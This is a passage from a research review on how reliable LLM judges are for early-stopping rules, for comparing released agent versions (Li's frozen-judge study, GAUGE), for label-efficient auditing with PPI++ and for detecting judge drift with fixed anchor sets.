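What the judge is asked to do seems to matter. Two altered versions of the system that lacked the pairwise comparisons stopped early without solving the task. One improved each reward program separately, and the other had the judge assess all the candidates at once. Each version had only one such run, and the first also lacked other parts of the system. Still, the results fit the rice study, where judges were better at ranking versions than at saying how good each one was.

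### Leaving a chain of reasoning early

Reasoning models often continue to write after they have settled on an answer. An *early-exit* rule asks for a provisional answer and a confidence score at intervals, and ends the reasoning when the score reaches a threshold. A developer can choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit:

1. Let the model reason to the end on several hundred questions with trusted answers, recording its provisional answer and confidence at each interval.
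2. Start with a very strict threshold, find where the rule would have stopped on each question, and count the wrong answers.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate. If it is within the risk limit, try a slightly looser threshold.
4. When a threshold fails, go back to the last one that passed.

With 500 questions, a risk limit of 5% and 95% confidence, a threshold passes only if at most 16 answers (3.2%) are wrong. The guarantee covers new questions of the same kind and, like the stopping rule by Hegazy and colleagues, depends on trusted labels for past runs.

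If a judge supplies the labels, the procedure limits the judged error rate instead, which is

judged error rate = FNR + J × true error rate.

Suppose the judge has an FPR of 0.30 and never rejects a correct answer. It catches 70% of wrong answers, so a judged error rate of 5% means a true error rate of 0.05 / 0.70, or 7.1%.

A larger calibration set can make this worse. With 500 questions, the safety margin keeps the judged rate at or below 3.2%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 4.6%. As the number of questions grows, the margin shrinks, and the true rate can approach 7.1% while the developer becomes more confident that it is below 5%.

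False rejections have the opposite effect. If the judge rejects 5% of correct answers, the expected judged error rate can't be below 5% even for a perfect model. Hardly any threshold will pass, so the model will nearly always reason to the end.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the limit. For the judge with an FPR of 0.30, a judged limit of 3.5% corresponds to a true limit of 5%. But the FPR has to be measured on the answers where the rule would stop. The model is confident in those answers, and confident wrong answers may also be more convincing to a judge. If the FPR on those answers were 0.60, a judged error rate of 5% would mean a true error rate of 12.5%.

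The developer can avoid both judges and answer keys by checking whether the early answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning. This limits how often stopping early changes the answer. If 10% of the answers after full reasoning are wrong and stopping early changes 5% of the answers, up to 15% of the early answers could be wrong.

### Testing a rule with known errors

The experiments on stopping differ in what triggers the rule and in how the researchers measured the result.

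| Study | Stopping signal | Measure of the result | Did the researchers vary judge error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | None, only scores for every version | Expert scores | No |
| Pan and colleagues | None, a fixed five revisions | Human scores | Only indirectly, through what the judge saw |
| Hammar and colleagues | Score from running the program | The same score, minus costs | No |
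| Shrivastava | Change in meaning, critic's approval, judge's score | The same judge's score | No |
| Morandi | Judge's score for agreement | Exact answers | In simulation only |
| Bilgin and colleagues | Judge's choice of answer, or the debaters' votes | Exact answers | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Trained moderator | Exact answers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Evaluation score | Known state of each simulated run | Random noise, in simulation only |
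| Triantafyllidis and colleagues | Model that reads a judge's comparisons | Simulator's record of success | Only for ranking, not for stopping |

Triantafyllidis and colleagues came close to directly testing how judge errors affect stopping when they gave their judge less evidence. The judge ranked a successful candidate first in all 12 trials with three episodes per candidate, but in only 16 of 30 trials with one. They did not measure how this difference affected decisions to stop.

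None of these studies added known errors to a real judge's verdicts and measured how the stopping point changed. Such a test would take little computation with Shrivastava's method, which applies every rule to the same saved drafts. Researchers would need a trusted label for every draft. They could then add errors to the judge's scores, such as random noise, a constant bias or a bias that grows with each round, and rerun the rule for each type of error. They could measure how many rounds too early or too late the rule stops, how often it returns a wrong answer, and how much worse its chosen draft is than the best one, according to the trusted labels.

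Researchers can use saved drafts to study the effect of judge errors only when the judge's output does nothing except end the loop. If the writer also reads the judge's comments, an error changes the next draft, so researchers would have to rerun the loop with the altered feedback.

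## Comparisons of released agent versions under a fixed judge

A developer deciding whether to release a new version of an agent usually compares it with the old version using the same judge. That judge can make different mistakes on each version. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li measured how much this affects comparisons on three sets of public agents.

| Agents | Tasks | Trusted label | Judges |
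| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 coding agents | 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | 3 |
| 2 customer-service agents | 155 tasks from tau-bench, four attempts each | Final state of a database | 4 |
| 4 web agents | 300 tasks from AgentRewardBench (1,106 runs) | Experts | 15 |

The coding agents all run on mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work from a command line. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, most of them upgrades to a newer model. The three judges were GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so there were 60 combinations of judge and pair. Each judge received the issue and the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code), but not the tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main results.

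### Separating the agent from its tasks

If a judge accepts 60% of one agent's failed patches and 40% of another's, something about the first agent's patches may mislead the judge, or that agent may have failed on issues where any wrong patch looks convincing. To tell these apart, Li compared each patch only with patches for the same issue that had the same test result. If the judge responds only to the issue and to whether the patch is correct, randomly swapping the agents' names within these groups should not change how much acceptance varies between agents. Li made 9,999 random swaps for each judge, and none produced as much variation as the real data.

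Li also split each judge's error on a pair of versions into two parts. The first is the error to expect if the judge treated the two versions' patches like other agents' patches for the same issues with the same test results, and the second is specific to the two versions. For example, if other agents' results imply that the new version should score four points above the old one, and the judge scores it ten points above, six points are version-specific. On the coding pairs, the expected part averaged 3.5 points and the version-specific part 6.4. Li could not make this split for tau-bench because it requires many other agents for comparison.

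### Effects on release decisions

The judges ranked the 35 coding agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 against the test results. But differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations (53%), compared with about 1% in simulations of a judge whose errors depended only on the issue and the test result.

Li counted a new version as an upgrade if the 95% interval for its improvement was entirely above zero. By the tests, nine of the 20 new versions were upgrades and the other 11 were unclear. The results from the judges differed from the test results in 11 of 60 cases. Eight of these were upgrades by a judge's scores but unclear by the tests, and the other three were upgrades only by the tests.

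Those eight decisions were overconfident but not necessarily wrong. In six of them, the tests also showed a gain, though it was small enough to be chance. In one pair, the new version ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning effort and newer software. Its test score changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. But GPT-5 mini measured a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol a gain of 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero.

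A judge of similar accuracy without agent-specific error would have disagreed with the tests in about 33% of decisions instead of 18%, because the actual judges had two errors that partly canceled. The new versions solved about six percentage points more of the issues on average, and a judge with a J of about 0.3 would shrink that gain to two points. But agent-specific error also added an average of 6.8 points in favor of the new versions, so the judges measured a gain of nearly nine. When a new version is no better, as in the Claude Sonnet example, there is no true gain to shrink, so nothing offsets the agent-specific error.

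The effects were milder for the web agents. Differential error was detectable in 10 of 90 comparisons, eight of which involved Llama 3.3, and no judge confidently ranked the worse agent higher.

The most serious error occurred on tau-bench and involved the definition of success. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the database in the right state on 71% of attempts and GPT-4o on 62%. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a developer who trusted it would have confidently released the worse agent.

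The agents' policy forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. In successful retail conversations, it broke the rule an average of 7.4 times each, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. The database check does not test for this rule, but the judge's prompt required the judge to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

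These citations are enough to explain the reversal. GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's, but the figure for Claude would be about 61% without the rejections that cite the rule. If following the policy matters to the developer, GPT-6 Sol may have been right to make those rejections, so the developer has to decide what counts as success before calling the difference a judge error.

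### False acceptance and capability

The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger coding agents than from weaker ones. Measured relative to other agents' failures on the same issues, the FPR was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The correlation between an agent's success rate and this adjusted FPR averaged 0.82 across the three judges. The judges also accepted a larger share of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller than the increase in FPR, so J fell as capability rose. The pattern was similar for web agents. All 15 judges accepted Llama 3.3's failures less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's more often.

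One possible explanation is that strong agents' failures are near misses. If so, judges should be more likely to accept a failure on a task that other agents solved. Li found this among the web agents and predicted it for the coding agents, but found the opposite there. The fitted false-acceptance rate was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that all other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved. The test is indirect, because failures on tasks that others solved aren't always near misses, but it doesn't support the explanation for code.

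Developers often show the judge the agent's final message as well, which might increase false acceptance. In Advani's study of customer-service agents, confident closing messages were associated with higher scores from judges. Li tested this on 21 coding agents and 100 issues. Each judge graded every patch without a message, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

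| Judge | Change in FPR from adding the agent's own message | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

The messages had no detectable effect, and the intervals make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. The unrelated messages had no detectable effect either. A judge can check a claim against a patch, which may be why these messages mattered less than Advani's results suggest.

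Faulty tests could create the link with capability even if the judges made no errors. If stronger agents write more correct patches that the tests wrongly fail, the judges would be right to accept them, but Li's method would count each acceptance as an error. To check, Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches using the official fix and the tests, but without the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disputed 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted and 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected.

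The judges' real error rates are therefore probably lower than the measured ones. But GPT-5.5 disputed stronger agents' failures no more often than weaker agents', and adjusting for the disputes lowered the average FPR by only two to four points. Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to explain the link. However, GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the judges' mistakes, and no person has yet reviewed the patches.

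After seeing these results, Li repeated the analysis on eight versions of OpenHands, a different coding agent. The correlation between capability and the adjusted FPR was 0.94, and it stayed above 0.91 when Li left out any one version, so the pattern is not specific to mini-SWE-agent. But the follow-up used the same 250 issues, tests and judges, so it would also repeat any pattern that those issues or tests had created.

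Both analyses are observational. The stronger agents also differ in their underlying models, computing budgets and release dates, and perhaps in how they write code, and any of these could explain why the judge accepts more of their failures. Whatever the cause, a judge will probably accept more of a stronger successor's failures than an audit of the old version would suggest.

### Close decisions

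*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a common release procedure on 25 agents that used models from six providers. In this procedure, a language model plays a customer, the agent handles the request, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 7. The developer releases the agent with the higher average score. The tasks and trusted labels came from tau2-bench.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the true success rates was 0.94. The judge's reliability in comparing two agents depended on how far apart they were.

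| Difference in measured success rate | Pairs | Judge preferred the worse agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points or more | 211 | 0.9% |
| Less than 10 points | 87 | 31.0% |

When two agents were less than five points apart, the judge preferred the worse one 45% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Some of these disagreements come from sampling error in the agents' measured success rates, each of which has a standard error of about four points. If two agents truly differ by five points and their results are independent, they will be measured in the wrong order about 19% of the time by chance. Bodhwani and colleagues also attribute the limit partly to the precision of the labels.

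Averaging four judges did not reduce the number of wrongly ranked close pairs, which stayed at 27 of 87, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to choose when the scores were too close halved the error rate to 14.8%, but it left more than half of the close pairs undecided. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two judges from competing companies, both put the three OpenAI agents in the top three, although those agents ranked third, seventh and ninth by true success.

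Customer satisfaction is a poor trusted label for these decisions. Three people rated 150 conversations, and the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the ones they found satisfying, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample. This is not very surprising, since the raters saw only the messages and were told to rate how the service felt, but it matters because developers often validate judges against such ratings. The judge, which also received the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, did better. In the main test, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations.

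When two agent versions perform similarly, a benchmark is often too small to identify the better one, however good the judge. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, using test results for all 500 problems and giving each software project equal weight. Only five of the 45 pairs had a stable winner, and none did after an adjustment for making 45 comparisons at once.

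### Reusing the old version's error rates

A developer who has labels for the old version might use the judge's error rates on that version to correct the new version's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Li's coding comparisons, this correction raised the average error in the measured change from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 estimates worse.

The correction divides the judges' favoritism, 6.8 points on average, by J, whose median ranged from 0.19 to 0.38 across judges. Dividing 6.8 by 0.3 gives about 23 points, close to the error that Li observed. In 35% of cases, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to 0% or 100%.

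Sampling noise alone would have increased the error much less. In two sets of simulations of judges without agent-specific error, the correction multiplied the error by 1.5 and 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. In Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates also gave a worse comparison than the raw verdicts.

The damage varied with the judge and the task, as the average errors show.

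| Data | Raw verdicts | Corrected with the other agent's error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agents, three judges | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |
| Coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 (partial data) | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Web agents | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Customer service, airline | about 7 points | 28 points |
| Customer service, retail | about 11 points | 46 points |

Huang used AgentRewardBench data from three web agents to fit a model that converts a judge's verdict into a probability of success, then applied the model to the fourth agent. This lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, in all eight tests. But a raw verdict counts as a prediction of 0% or 100%, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when it is wrong, so less extreme predictions alone can lower the score. A correction can therefore improve predictions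 for individual runs and still favor one agent over another.

### How many labels a judge saves

Auditing both versions on a random sample of tasks with PPI++ avoids this problem, but in Li's study the judge contributed little to the result.

| Method, with 80 of the 250 coding tasks labeled | Average width of the 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| Labels only | 14.9 points |
| Labels and verdicts, PPI++ | 14.2 points |
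| Labels and verdicts, untuned prediction-powered inference | 19.8 points |

PPI++ made the interval only 5% narrower. The two versions usually solved or failed the same issues, so differences between the judge's verdicts on them correlated only weakly with differences in their true results (typically 0.21). On average, adding the verdicts made 100 labels as informative as 108 labels without them for comparing two versions, and as informative as 113 for estimating one version's success rate. Averaging the verdicts of all three judges raised the 108 to only about 115. On the web agents, a judge narrowed the interval by 13%.

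An interval 14 points wide is also too wide for many release decisions, since half of the 20 version pairs differed by less than five points. Li calculates how many labeled tasks a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on future tasks, if the versions' results differ on a quarter of tasks. The developer would need about 778 without a judge, 613 with one as informative as those for the web agents, and 740 with a correlation of 0.21. All three numbers exceed the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If good tests already exist, the developer can run them on every task, so using a judge to reduce the number of labels matters most when experts have to provide them.

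### What re-scoring a fixed set can certify

A company that provides a judge over the internet may update it without notice. To detect this, a developer can keep a fixed set of human-labeled outputs, called *anchors*, and have the judge rescore them regularly. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026; the frozen-judge study is by Jiapeng Li) tested this method. Since the anchors and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can cause a lasting shift in the gap between its scores and the human ones. The method uses the same kind of betting test as a confidence sequence, so the developer can check for drift after every score.

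The tests used simulated streams of real outputs. Partway through each stream, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in four of 60 runs for each type of output. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams where nothing had changed.

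Anchors cannot reveal errors that new outputs cause. In the frozen-judge study, GPT-6 Sol's FPR ranged from 2% to 69% depending on which agent had written the patches. Re-scoring the anchors would not detect this difference, because they don't include the new agent's patches. Anchors can also miss a change in the judge if it affects only kinds of output they don't include.

A judge that has always made the same mistakes has a constant gap from the human scores, so a stable result doesn't show that the judge is accurate, even on the anchors. The frozen-judge study resubmitted 100 old patches to the same three judges, and 86% to 91% of the verdicts matched the originals. The differences could have come from chance or from an update, so a few changed verdicts don't prove that the judge has changed. A developer has to label some of a new version's outputs to learn the judge's error rates on that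 version.
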